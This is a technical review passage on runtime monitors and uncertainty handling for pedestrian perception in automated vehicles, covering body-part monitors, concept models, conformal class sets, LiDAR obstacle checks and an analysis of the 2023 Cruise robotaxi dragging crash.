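This gives 0.049 for the dots and 0.018 for the blood vessels, so the system asks for confirmation of the dots. If the person confirms them, the probability rises to 90.5% and the system answers. On a set of skin images with τ = 0.05, the safeguard answered 4.3% of cases without help and 52.9% after selected concepts were set to their true values, with a 20% limit on confirmations. All the published percentages for this set are multiples of one seventieth, so 4.3% is probably three images.

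If the final probabilities are calibrated, at least a fraction 1 − τ of the answers are correct. Otherwise, engineers can set the threshold with a statistical test on separate data. Either way, the data must resemble operating conditions. The formula also assumes that the concepts are independent given the image.

This method works well when a detector gives an uncertain prediction for a hidden part, but fails when it confidently infers the part from its surroundings. Ngo and colleagues ranked the joint concept model's answers by this kind of propagated probability and kept enough of the most confident ones to match OCVE's coverage on new birds. Of these, 93% were wrong, including every answer in the most confident tenth. The full-image readers were wrong 24% of the time. The comparison did not include Joren and colleagues' complete system or any human confirmation, but it shows that averaging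 over uncertainty cannot correct confident but wrong readings.

The ranking did much better after Ngo and colleagues adjusted for the bias towards familiar classes or limited the choice to new classes. The best competing systems were then about three to eight times as risky as OCVE, which is still a clear advantage for OCVE but far smaller than the comparison with the joint model suggests.

Any method that depends on many parts loses coverage quickly as its readings of those parts get worse. Skirzyński and colleagues used concept models to check images of completed Sudoku boards, which are valid only if all 27 rows, columns and blocks are. With a target of 99% accuracy, a standard concept model returned an answer for 80% of sharp images and 59% of blurry ones. Each concept detector was only a few percentage points less accurate on the blurry images, but the share of boards with at least one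 error rose from a quarter to more than half. Independent errors at rates of 1% and 3% per concept would produce about the same shares, 24% (1 − 0.99²⁷) and 56% (1 − 0.97²⁷).

Human confirmation also has to be reliable where the detector is not. In the robot task, Skirzyński and colleagues compared a simulated expert with a language model, each about 80% accurate at correcting concepts. The expert's corrections achieved 42% of the improvement that perfect corrections would bring, and the language model's only 11%. The language model's errors were concentrated on whether the robot had knees, which the detector also got wrong most often.

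Other systems return a set of classes with a statistical guarantee. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (Zhang, Barry and Brandao, 2025) describes one that learns a list of expected concepts for each class and keeps every class whose list is close enough to the predicted concepts. If none is close enough, the system rejects the image. But a hidden saddle with a score near 0 adds almost a full point to the distance from "bicycle", just as an absent saddle would, so this method needs a separate way to represent unseen parts.

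Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models*, build one set of possible classes and another of possible concept combinations, then remove any member of either set that the table cannot match to a member of the other. The guarantee weakens in proportion to errors in the table. For example, if the concept set contains the true combination 95% of the time and the table then leads to the right class in 90% of those cases, the method guarantees only that the classes derived from the concept set include the right one at least 85.5% of the time.

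The guarantee also requires calibration images drawn from the same conditions the classifier meets in operation. A test set of familiar birds would not meet this requirement for new combinations of parts, where OCVE's table is most useful.

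## Body parts as a check on a person detector

Schwaiger and colleagues use a body-part detector only as a runtime monitor. It checks an ordinary person detector for missed people and for phantoms, which are detections where there is no person.

### Two overlap rules

The person detector and the part detector both draw rectangular boxes. The monitor measures how much of each part box lies inside each person box. It reports a suspected phantom if, for some person box, every part box in the image satisfies

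overlap(person, part) < α₁ × area(part)

It reports a missed person if, for some part box, every person box in the image satisfies

overlap(person, part) < α₂ × area(part)

Schwaiger and colleagues chose the thresholds α₁ and α₂, both between 0 and 1, to give the best score, so the results probably look a little better than they should.

Suppose both thresholds are 0.5 and a street image shows a woman at a bus stop, a coat on a railing, and a man behind a parked car with only his head visible. The person detector draws boxes around the woman and the coat. The part detector finds the woman's head and torso and the man's head. The woman's torso lies inside her box, so the monitor accepts that box. No part overlaps the coat's box, so the monitor reports a suspected phantom. Of the 900 pixels in the man's head box, 200 fall inside the woman's box. That is less than half, so the monitor reports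 a missed person.

If the man stood closer to the woman and 600 of those pixels fell inside her box, the monitor would raise no alert, because it does not check whether a person box already contains a head. It is therefore weakest in crowds. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) sorts missed pedestrians by whether objects, other pedestrians or both hid them. Schwaiger and colleagues do not break down their results this way, so the results do not show how much this weakness matters.

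### Three versions of the monitor

Schwaiger and colleagues compared three sources for the second set of boxes: a separately trained person detector, a separate body-part detector, and a single network trained to find both whole people and parts. The eight kinds of part were heads, torsos, hands, feet, upper arms, lower arms, upper legs and lower legs. They built each version with three detection networks, FCOS, YOLOX and Cascade R-CNN, and trained all of them on images from DensePose, a subset of COCO in which people's body parts are outlined.

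The tests used 11,691 images from COCO and 2,971 from Pascal VOC, another collection of everyday photographs. The table shows what share of the images with a missed person triggered an alert. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), in brackets, is 0 if alerts are unrelated to errors and 1 if they match perfectly.

| Images | Network | Second person detector | Separate part detector | Joint detector |
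|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | FCOS | 10% (0.22) | 44% (0.45) | 52% (0.55) |
| COCO | YOLOX | 20% (0.34) | 40% (0.49) | 45% (0.53) |
| COCO | Cascade R-CNN | 3% (0.13) | 42% (0.45) | 52% (0.53) |
| Pascal VOC | FCOS | 18% (0.22) | 43% (0.41) | 49% (0.49) |
| Pascal VOC | YOLOX | 23% (0.34) | 33% (0.41) | 45% (0.49) |
| Pascal VOC | Cascade R-CNN | 6% (0.15) | 38% (0.37) | 49% (0.46) |

A body-part detector is a much better check on a person detector than a second person detector is. The second person detector mostly misses the same people as the first, whereas a part detector can find a missed person by detecting any one of their body parts.

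Even so, the best version gives no alert for nearly half of the images with a missed person. With the joint FCOS network, the monitor raised an alert on 1,982 of the 3,834 COCO images that contained a missed person, and on 355 of the 7,857 other images (4.5%). Among the images without an alert, 20% contained a missed person, compared with 33% of all images. The lack of an alert is therefore only weak evidence that the detector found everyone.

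The monitor might also find fewer missed people if the person detector were better, because there would be fewer to find. Those who were still missed would probably be harder for a part detector to find too. The person detectors in this test were weak on COCO, with an average precision of 27 to 43 out of 100, compared with at least 97 on DensePose.

The claim in the paper's abstract that the monitor reduces missed detections "by factors of up to 9" is easy to misread. The factor compares scores, each calculated as the number of missed people the monitor located minus the number of body parts it reported where there was no person. On COCO, this score was up to nine times as high with body parts as with a second person detector.

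Suppose, using invented numbers, that the person detector misses 1,000 people. A second person detector locates 60 of them and reports 10 phantoms, for a balance of 50. A part detector locates 500 of them and reports 50 phantom parts, for a balance of 450, nine times as high. But replacing the second person detector with the part detector reduces the number of people still missed only from 940 to 500.

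### Why a missing part should not cancel a detection

The monitor was poor at finding phantoms. Its MCC was 0.17 to 0.36 with a separate part detector and 0.06 to 0.15 with the joint one. Joint training did reduce the number of images with at least one phantom by 25% to 50%. One likely reason for the low scores is that badly placed boxes also count as phantoms. A box around only the upper half of a person counts as one, but the monitor accepts it because it contains a head and a torso.

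Schwaiger and colleagues also counted how many phantoms and real people the system would delete if it removed every suspected phantom. It would usually delete only slightly more phantoms than real people with a separate part detector, and more real people than phantoms with a second person detector.

The two kinds of alert therefore deserve different treatment. A visible head is evidence of a person even if everything else is hidden, so one detected part that matches no person box should be enough to raise an alert. A person box with no detected parts may be a false detection, but it may also contain a person whose parts are hidden, dark or too small to detect, so it is safer to mark the box as doubtful than to delete it.

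Some systems use a second detector as a gate. *Person Recognition at Altitude and Range* (2025) describes a system for identifying people at a distance, whose main detector sometimes mistook traffic cones for people. The system keeps a detection only if a second detector also finds a body there. This gate makes sense when the main danger is trying to identify a cone as a person. In a vehicle, if each detector independently missed 5% of pedestrians, the gated system would miss nearly 10% of them. A monitor that responds when either detector finds someone would miss 0.25%.

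*Interpretable Model-Agnostic Plausibility Verification for 2D Object Detectors* (Keser, Schwalbe and colleagues, 2023) describes a check designed specifically for phantom detections. The check crops the image to each detected box and converts the crop into an outline drawing that is largely independent of colour and lighting. A small concept bottleneck model then scores five parts (head, arm, torso, leg and hand) and infers the class from those scores. If this class differs from the detector's, the check raises an alarm.

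The outline drawing made the model much more robust to simulated fog, which reduced its accuracy on people only from 87.4% to 84.7%. The accuracy of the same model on ordinary crops fell from 89.3% to 34.6%. But the check caught only 4% of about 3,000 apparent phantom people on COCO. Keser and colleagues inspected more than 50 of the phantoms it had not flagged and found that most were labelling errors, so the share of real phantoms it catches is probably higher than 4%.

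On KITTI, a set of driving images, the check at first found 1% of false person detections. After further training on the detector's own mistakes, it found 95%, and 72% of its alarms were correct. The other 28% flagged correct boxes, which a gate would have deleted. The labels for the further training recorded only whether each box was wrong, so nothing in that training required the part scores to stay accurate. Keser and colleagues acknowledge that a crop showing half a person looks the same whether something hides the other half or the box is in the wrong place. They leave the problem of people the detector misses to future work.

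### Failures that both detectors share

An assurance case needs far less test data if the monitor's errors are independent of the detector's. If each missed one person in 1,000, both would miss the same person once in a million. A tester would need about 3 million independent examples without an error to demonstrate that rate directly at 95% confidence. Demonstrating a rate of one in 1,000 for each component takes only about 3,700 such examples per component.

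Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, set out this argument and then tested its main assumption. They trained image classifiers with different data, architectures and starting weights, and the errors still had a correlation of about 0.60. If two components each fail with probability p and their failures have correlation ρ, then

P(both fail) = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

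With p = 0.001 and ρ = 0.6, this is about 6 in 10,000, or 600 times the rate for independent failures. Gottschalk and colleagues removed the correlation through special training, but this made the individual networks less accurate. Giving the networks data from different simulated sensors worked better, although some correlation remained. These experiments used small images of characters and everyday objects, so the correlation of 0.60 may not apply to pedestrian detectors.

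An assurance case doesn't have to assume that the detector and the monitor fail independently if testers measure how often the monitor gives no alert when the detector has missed someone. With Schwaiger and colleagues' part-based monitors, this happened in 48% to 67% of the images with a missed person. But those images were everyday photographs, and how often both systems fail together depends on the conditions. Darkness can hide a pedestrian's outline and hands together, and a van that hides everything except a shoe leaves little for either system to detect. Testers would have to measure the rate separately for each such condition.

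A parked car that hides only the legs is a more favourable case. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) tested eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians in European cities, labelled to show which joints were visible. Hidden lower-body joints raised miss rates the most. At one setting, the detector ALFNet missed 34% of all pedestrians. Its miss rate was 28.7 percentage points higher when the left ankle was hidden than when it was visible, but only 4.4 points higher when the nose was hidden. Many of the missed people must still have had a visible head or arm, which a part detector could find. In other cases the legs are the visible part, as they were in the Cruise robotaxi crash of October 2023.

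The joint detector had the highest MCC for missed people in every row of the table, but it is the least independent. The same layers produce both the person boxes and the part boxes, so a fault in those layers can remove a person and all their parts at once. An average score on ordinary photographs is weak evidence about such rare faults. The separate detectors are not fully independent either, since they learned from the same DensePose images and may share any gaps in them.

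Monitors often have such gaps. *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues, 2021) tested three monitors built from the same training data as the classifiers they checked. Across 79 sets of unfamiliar or altered images, the monitors were no more accurate than random alarms. For a safety function, a separate part detector trained on different images is therefore a better choice than the joint network, even if it scores a few points lower.

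### Failure predictors in 2026

Newer monitors mostly do without parts. They learn to predict from a detector's internal features whether it has missed something. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, compare the features of a YOLOv8 detector with those of DINO, a general-purpose vision network. Two encoders convert the features into lists of 64 numbers, e₁ and e₂, and the safety score is the cosine of the angle between them:

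s = e₁·e₂ / (‖e₁‖ ‖e₂‖)

The system accepts an image only if the score is high enough. Two random lists of 64 numbers are nearly always close to perpendicular, so their score is near 0. The system should therefore reject an image if both networks output effectively random lists for it.

Zimmermann and colleagues set the threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate. On COCO, the detector found 64.3% of people across all images and 84.5% of those in accepted images. The gain comes entirely from rejecting difficult images, which another component or a person must handle. Some of the gain may come from rejecting crowded images, because the training labels mark an image as unsafe if the detector misses even one person.

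The method performed much worse on unfamiliar images. In rain, snow and fog, the share of people found rose only from 66.1% to 71.4%. On cartoons, the detector found just 19.3% of the people in accepted images, so the method often failed to reject images as expected. The average across six unfamiliar types of image was 34.2%, although Zimmermann and colleagues write in their conclusion that the method reaches 85% on such images too.

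Two other predictors were tested on driving data. Keser and Knoll (2026), in *LFA*, combine features from several layers of a detector to predict whether it has missed a vehicle or a person. The predictor's AUROC was between 0.72 and 0.91 (0.5 is guessing), and it failed to flag 3% to 21% of the frames with a miss. The 3% comes from the test with the 0.72 AUROC, which implies that the predictor also flagged at least 26% of the frames without a miss in that test.

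*TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) monitors a detector that uses LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses. It summarises the detector's features over four successive frames, because occlusion often builds up gradually. Using four frames instead of one raised the AUROC from 0.686 to 0.704.

| Monitor and test | Alerts when something was missed | Alerts when nothing was missed |
|---|---|---|
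| Body parts, joint FCOS, COCO | 52% | 4.5% |
| LFA, Faster R-CNN, BDD100K driving images | 97% | at least 26% |
| TRIM, nuScenes driving data | 50% | 24% |
| TRIM, stricter setting | 95% | 76% |

The rows come from different data and sensors, so they can't be used to rank the methods, but they show the downside of catching nearly every miss. Yatbaz and colleagues therefore describe their monitor as a supporting signal, not a safety mechanism in its own right. The newer predictors flag a whole image or frame, whereas an unexplained body part gives the vehicle's planner a possible location for the missed person.

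Even a 4.5% false-alert rate would be troublesome in video. At ten frames a second, that is one false alert about every two seconds, though in practice the alerts would come in clusters. In *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022) therefore measure how much danger a monitor removes, how much remains, and how much the monitor interferes with the system's job. They simulated a car approaching a pedestrian who steps out between parked cars, and added a monitor that stopped the car whenever the image lost contrast or a detection box appeared suddenly.

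Measured by the detector errors it caught, the monitor removed about three quarters of the hazard with little downside. But when the whole car was evaluated, the monitor prevented only half of the accidents. It also reduced driving time by 80%, partly because the car never restarted after an alarm.

None of the tests of the newer predictors breaks down results by how much of a person was hidden. Yatbaz and colleagues' error label also covers any road user in the vehicle's path, so a predictor could score well mainly by flagging missed cars. To support a claim about half-hidden pedestrians, a tester would have to count alerts separately for people behind objects and people behind other people, at several levels of occlusion.

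## The Cruise crash of October 2023: visible legs, no pedestrian

On the evening of 2 October 2023, an empty robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) along the road. One of its cameras had her feet and lower legs in view the whole time. She survived with severe injuries.

Most public information about the crash comes from an investigation report that Cruise (2024) filed with California's public utilities regulator. Exponent, an engineering consultancy that Cruise hired, wrote the technical part, and the public version omits many passages about the software. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) merges the report's several timelines into one. Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, advises readers to assume that the report shows Cruise in the best possible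 light.

### From tracked pedestrian to "occupied space"

The woman crossed against a "Do Not Walk" signal, passed in front of the robotaxi and stopped in the next lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. A human driver in a Nissan hit her there without braking, and the impact threw her into the robotaxi's lane. The table gives times relative to the moment the robotaxi hit her.

| Seconds | Event |
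|---|---|
| −38.3 | The robotaxi's LiDAR detects the woman, and the software correctly classifies her as a pedestrian |
| −7.9 to −5.3 | She crosses the robotaxi's lane while it accelerates from 5.5 to 13.5 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at about 22 mph |
| About −2.0 | Classification and tracking become intermittent |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of where it will hit her |
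| −0.41 | The software predicts a collision with unclassified "occupied space" |
| −0.3 | It correctly classifies her as a pedestrian for the last time |
| −0.25 | It sends braking and steering commands |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph, and the software registers a side impact |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her at up to 7.7 mph |
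| 5.8 | The software detects a mismatch between the wheel speeds and begins another stop |
| 8.8 | The robotaxi stops for good |

The car could brake in an emergency without recognising a person, because Cruise had programmed it to treat an unclassified object in its path as a possible pedestrian. That assumption was right here, but the car did not command braking until half a second after the woman landed in its lane, and it slowed by only 0.5 mph before it hit her.

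Exponent calculated that a braking command 0.78 seconds before the Cruise car hit the pedestrian would have avoided contact. It also concluded that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted when the Nissan hit her. These findings are hard to reconcile, because the Nissan hit her 2.1 seconds before the Cruise car had to brake. A human driver would probably have hit her too, since people typically need 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night and then about another second to stop.

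The software had also predicted paths for the Nissan and the woman that were consistent with a collision, but it did not consider that the two might collide. Some Cruise employees later called the scenario an "insane hypothetical". But in August 2026, an SUV in Dallas knocked a man into the lane of a Waymo robotaxi, according to police cited in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*. An assurance case for a city robotaxi should therefore include pedestrians whom other vehicles have just struck.

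### How the car hid the woman from its own sensors

Just before impact, the car's body blocked most of the LiDAR's view of the woman. LiDAR beams can't pass through the bonnet, which leaves a blind area close to the car that extends furthest out near the ground.

Suppose, using invented dimensions, that the sensor is 1.8 metres above the road and 1.5 metres behind the front edge of a bonnet 0.9 metres high. The lowest unobstructed line of sight then drops 0.6 metres for every metre forward and reaches the road 1.5 metres ahead of the car. A person lying on the road, with her body reaching a height of 0.3 metres, would disappear from view within a metre of the car. If she raised a foot to 0.6 metres, it would remain visible until it was half a metre away.

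In the actual crash, the LiDAR had only one of the woman's legs in view, bent up and out towards the next lane. The software used recent tracking data to work out which side of the car had been hit. Exponent found that inconsistent detections had made these data wrong about her position, so the software placed her beside the car when she was in front of it.

Her feet and lower legs were visible to the wide-angle camera on the car's left side from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected the legs while she was under the car, but never classified or tracked either the legs or the woman. In *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, Koopman (2024) suggests that the training data contained no images of legs sticking out from under a vehicle. Koopman argues that recognising the legs in the side camera's images could have prevented the dragging, so the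 car did not need an extra sensor underneath.

### Why the car moved again

According to Exponent, the root cause of the dragging was that the software misclassified a frontal collision as a side impact. After a frontal collision with a pedestrian, the car should have made an emergency stop and stayed where it was. Instead, the software had it pull over and stop in the outermost lane, a less drastic response meant for side impacts.

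The perception failure that mattered to this choice was the wrong position, not the loss of the label "pedestrian". After a collision, Cruise's software treated anything other than a motor vehicle or other large object as a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian or cyclist, so it already assumed that the car might have hit a person.

A map error also contributed. The car was already in the outermost lane, where the pull-over was supposed to end, but the map mislabelled the edge of that lane. With a correct map, the car might well have stayed still even though it had misclassified the collision as a side impact.

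The remaining cause was the rule that allowed the car to move without waiting for help. The car set off 0.05 seconds after stopping. Remote staff in Arizona connected to it within about five seconds of the impact, when it was already dragging the woman. Koopman considers it poor design to let a car move on its own after hitting something presumed to be a person. This criticism would hold even if the impact really had been from the side, since a person hit from the side can also end up under a wheel.

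Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. The dragging was therefore a systematic failure, and reliable components would not have prevented it.

### What "minimal risk condition" means

Cruise designed the pull-over to bring the car to a minimal risk condition. SAE J3016, a widely used set of definitions for automated driving, defines this as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. Koopman points out that, despite the name, the risk does not have to be the lowest possible.

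If a sensor fails in moving traffic, the side of the road is usually a safer place to stop than the middle. But if a person is under the car, any movement can injure them further, so the safest action is to stay put. Koopman recommends that a car should not move after a collision until the position of every vulnerable road user is clear, including anyone who may be under the car.

Cruise's cars had repeatedly blocked streets and obstructed emergency services, so the company had a reason to clear the lane quickly. Koopman suggests that public criticism of these obstructions may have influenced the rule, although the investigation report does not say so.

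The dragging ended because the woman's body made the wheels slip. The left rear wheel's rotation no longer matched the others', and the software treated this as a loss of driving capability and stopped the car. Without that check, the pull-over might have continued for up to 100 feet. The check needed no information about people and did not share the cameras' and LiDAR's blind spots, but it reacted only after the car had dragged her for about four seconds.

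### The recall

In November 2023, Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) locates the defect in the collision detection subsystem, which could make a car pull over instead of staying still after a collision with a pedestrian who was low on the ground in the car's path. Cruise updated the subsystem's software and said that an updated car "would have remained stationary" in the October crash.

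The recall report does not explain how the update achieves this, or claim that the updated software recognises legs. It also does not cover the car's acceleration towards a pedestrian in a crosswalk, which Koopman considers inconsistent with California traffic law.

Cruise estimated that the defect could lead to another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over five million miles. The chance of at least one such collision in five million miles would be about 5% if the true rate were one in 100 million miles, and about 39% if it were one in 10 million. One crash isn't enough to determine the rate, but it makes the lower rate less plausible.

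The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), had opened an investigation into how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the agency reviewed 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians, five of which involved a collision. It closed the investigation in January 2025, citing the recall and the end of Cruise's operations. The updated software therefore never established a record in regular driverless service.

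### What a part check could have changed

The public record does not show that Cruise used a part-based classifier, so any effect a part check would have had on this crash is conjecture. Schwaiger and colleagues' monitor flags feet and lower legs that have no detected person around them. The legs were visible from the moment of impact, so such a monitor would have had about 1.8 seconds to raise an alert before the car moved again.

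A part-based monitor might have missed the legs, since Schwaiger and colleagues' monitor missed many people even in everyday photographs. Legs beside a wheel, seen at night through a wide-angle lens, are probably harder to recognise. A part detector trained on the same images as the main system would also have lacked examples of people trapped under cars.

A correct alert that only added the label "person" would not have helped, because the post-collision software already assumed that the car might have hit someone. Legs in the left side camera could even have seemed to confirm a side impact. To prevent the dragging, the car would have needed a rule to remain stationary if it detected any body part beside or under it after a collision, until a human had checked.

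Such a rule can tolerate many false alarms, because a false alarm would only make a car that has already stopped after a collision block the lane for longer. Engineers could therefore set a much lower alert threshold for a stopped car than for a moving one.

The absence of an alert should not allow the car to move, however. Suppose that after a car hits an unidentified object, there is an even chance that a person is underneath. Suppose also that the monitor performs as it did on COCO, where it gave an alert for 52% of images with a missed person and 4.5% of the others. If it gives no alert, the chance that someone is under the car is still

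0.48 / (0.48 + 0.955) ≈ 33%

At those odds, the car should stay stopped until it has positive evidence that the space around and beneath it is clear, or approval from a person who has looked.

The software could also have used its earlier detections. It had tracked the woman for about 36 seconds before the tracking became intermittent. She was then unseen, but no data indicated that she had left the area. Koopman recommends that cars account for people who have dropped out of tracking. Doing so would have justified waiting even if her legs had been hidden too.

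### When no part is visible

A part check can't find a person who is completely hidden. On 23 January 2026, a nine-year-old girl in Santa Monica, California, got out of a car queuing at a stop sign and hurried across the road through the gap in front of it. A Waymo robotaxi coming the other way at 17 mph braked but hit her, causing minor injuries. These details come from the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), published before the board had determined the cause.

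Waymo says its system detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and that the car had slowed to under 6 mph when it hit her, according to The Independent's *Waymo hits child near California elementary school*. If so, recognition was not the main problem, and a part detector could have gained at most a fraction of a second by detecting a hand or foot before the rest of her came into view.

A lower speed would probably have helped more than detecting the child's foot early. Suppose a car takes 0.3 seconds to start braking and then slows by 7 metres per second every second. It needs 6.4 metres to stop from 17 mph and 2.8 metres from 10 mph, which is 3.6 metres less. Detecting a foot 0.2 seconds before the rest of the child would let the car stop 1.5 metres sooner at 17 mph. NHTSA opened a separate investigation (*ODI Resume*, 2026) to examine whether the car was cautious enough so close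 to a school at drop-off time.

The Waymo car also behaved differently after the collision. It stopped in its lane and stayed there while a remote worker called the emergency services. It moved to the kerb only when the worker later directed it to.

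## Passing a set of possible classes to the vehicle's planner

A moving car has to steer and brake even when its classifier abstains. When the visible parts fit more than one class, the car's planner, the software that chooses its path and speed, therefore needs more information than an abstention provides.

### A fast classifier and a slow one

*A Safety Assurable Human-Inspired Perception Architecture* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2022) proposes a design based on the psychological distinction between quick intuition and deliberate reasoning. A neural network quickly gives each class a probability from the object's appearance. If no class is clearly the most probable and there is time, a slower stage considers alternatives and tests them with yes-or-no checks of the image. For example, flowers tied to a bicycle's frame may confuse the fast network. The slow stage can identify the flowers and disregard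 them because they are irrelevant to whether someone is riding.

Many of these checks would concern parts, such as whether a person's feet are on the pedals, so a part-based classifier could perform some of them. But if a parked car hides the feet, reasoning cannot show where they are.

When there is no time for the slow stage, the fast network gives the planner a credible set, the smallest group of classes whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen level. In Salay and Czarnecki's example, the network sees a person walking beside a bicycle and assigns probabilities of 0.55 to cyclist, 0.40 to pedestrian and 0.05 to car. A system that picks the most probable class misclassifies the person as a cyclist. At a level of 95%, the credible set contains cyclist and the correct class, pedestrian. The planner then chooses an action that is safe for both, such as slowing down and leaving enough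 room for someone who might stop or turn.

If the probabilities are calibrated, the set contains the true class at least 95% of the time, so an action that is safe for every class in the set is safe at least 95% of the time. The set could still omit the true class for up to one object in 20. At 99%, the set in the example would also have to include "car". Salay and Czarnecki did not build or test the design, so there are no measurements of how large the sets would be in traffic.

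Leaving the true class out of the set is sometimes harmless. For example, a car may treat a distant pedestrian and a distant cyclist the same way. *The missing link* (2021) offers a safety-case template built around hazardous misperception patterns, which are perception errors that can lead to a dangerous action. Engineers could use a list of these patterns to decide which confusions need a stricter level than 95%.

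### When the guarantee holds

Neural networks do not automatically produce calibrated probabilities. One remedy is conformal prediction, which *SafePath* (2025) uses to select driving paths. To apply it to classes, engineers take labelled images that the network has not trained on and score how poorly the true class fits each image, for instance as 1 minus the probability the network assigns to that class. They then find the threshold that about 95% of these scores fall below. In operation, the set passed to the planner contains every class whose score is below that threshold.

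The sets can be relied on to contain the true class 95% of the time only if the calibration images resemble what the car meets on the road, and even then the 95% is an average over all images. Suppose people are in clear view in 90% of images and half hidden in the other 10%. If the sets contain the true class in 98% of the clear images and 68% of the half-hidden ones, they still reach 95% overall. An assurance case therefore needs a separate figure for half-hidden people.

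The set also leaves out how likely and how serious each possibility is, and *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) notes that such sets provide no quantitative assessment of risk. If the network assigns 0.96 to "cyclist" and 0.04 to "pedestrian", the 95% credible set contains only "cyclist". A 4% chance of a pedestrian may still be a good reason to slow down, so "pedestrian" should have a much lower threshold for inclusion than "car".

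Finally, there has to be an action that is safe for every class in the set. Suppose the set contains "child" and "plastic bag", and a truck is following closely. Braking hard for a bag could cause a rear-end collision, and driving on could kill a child. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (2025) proves that a cautious decision-maker who knows only the set does best by choosing the action whose worst outcome is least bad. Here that means braking, even though braking is not safe for every class in the set.

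### What hidden parts cost

Hidden parts enlarge the set because they often distinguish two classes. If the feet are in view, the network may give "pedestrian" a probability of 0.97, and the set has one member. If a parked car hides the feet, both classes stay in the set. A class-part table gives a similar set of compatible classes, but the probability that this set contains the true class is unknown unless testers measure how often it does.

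Suppose a car passes 100 cyclists an hour, and parked cars hide the legs of 20 of them. If the set includes "pedestrian" for 5% of the cyclists whose legs are visible and 60% of those whose legs are hidden, the car slows needlessly for 4 + 12 = 16 cyclists an hour, compared with 5 if it could see everyone's legs.

*The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2026) tests whether passing on uncertainty about class improves driving. It compares HAICU and Trajectron++, two nearly identical programs that predict where other road users will go. Only HAICU takes the probability of each class as an input. On driving data that included these probabilities, HAICU's best predictions over three seconds were off by 0.63 metres on average, compared with 0.72 for Trajectron++.

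In simulated driving with eight-second predictions, the car scored 0.79 with HAICU, 0.55 with Trajectron++, and 0.72 with a rule that everyone keeps their current velocity. However, the simulator's data contain no class probabilities, so HAICU ran without the input that sets it apart. The result suggests that training with class uncertainty produced a better predictor, but it does not measure the benefit of passing that uncertainty on while driving.

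Shah and colleagues also scaled the uncertainty in HAICU's predicted positions. When they raised it from a quarter of its original level to the full level, progress fell from 70% to 60% of an expert driver's, and the average time to collision rose from 2.3 to 3.2 seconds. The standard errors are large enough that chance could explain both changes. Raising the uncertainty above its original level did not increase the time to collision any further. Overstating uncertainty therefore does not reliably make a car safer, and needlessly large sets of classes may not either.

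### Braking without a class

For some decisions, the car doesn't need the class at all. Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Verifiable Obstacle Detection*, point out that a path is free of collisions if it never enters the combined area of all the obstacles,

O₁ ∪ O₂ ∪ … ∪ Oₘ

where each O is the area one obstacle occupies. Cruise's car used the same principle when it braked for "occupied space".

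Bansal and colleagues analysed Depth Clustering, a LiDAR method that detects obstacles using geometry instead of a neural network. A LiDAR sends out a stack of beams at fixed angles, and on a flat road each beam lands further away than the one below it. An upright object makes the line between two neighbouring landing points turn sharply upwards, and the method marks an obstacle when the slope changes by more than 10 degrees.

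Because the beam angles are known, engineers can calculate the smallest obstacle that the method is certain to detect at each distance. For the main LiDAR in Waymo's public driving data, that obstacle is less than half a metre tall anywhere within 75 metres. Sixteen clear-weather scenes contained 7,565 sightings of obstacles that posed a collision risk, and an automatic check confirmed that the method detected 7,402 of them. Bansal and colleagues inspected the other 163 by hand and found no real misses, attributing them to inaccurate labels or to a vehicle that the method had split into several boxes. Many of the sightings come from successive frames, so the geometric proof is stronger evidence than the count.

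Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Perception Simplex*, run this detector alongside ordinary driving software. If it finds an obstacle on a collision course that the main software has missed, the car brakes. This guarantees that the car stops in time for a stationary obstacle as long as its speed is below

v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

where a is the braking deceleration, L is the computing delay and D is the distance available for stopping. For the simulated car and obstacles at least 0.75 metres high, the limit was 17.7 metres per second, or about 40 mph. When the team deleted a stationary vehicle from the main software's detections, the outcomes below this speed matched those of a car that braked from the start.

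The limit assumes the car brakes at 7.5 m/s². If a wet road reduces that to 4 m/s², the formula gives a limit of about 13 m/s (29 mph). Haze and fog also shorten the LiDAR's range. The proof doesn't cover a person lying on the road, who is lower than 0.75 metres, or anything so close that no beam reaches the ground between it and the car. On Waymo's main LiDAR, that blind area extends 6.7 metres, so the method would need other sensors to detect someone trapped under the car.

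The safety layer acts only when the main software has missed an object. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a deer that jumps into the road. Once the main software detects the deer, the layer releases the brakes even if the car then hits it, because hitting the deer may avoid a worse crash with other traffic. The layer therefore gives no protection if the main software detects a crouching child but classifies the child as a plastic bag.

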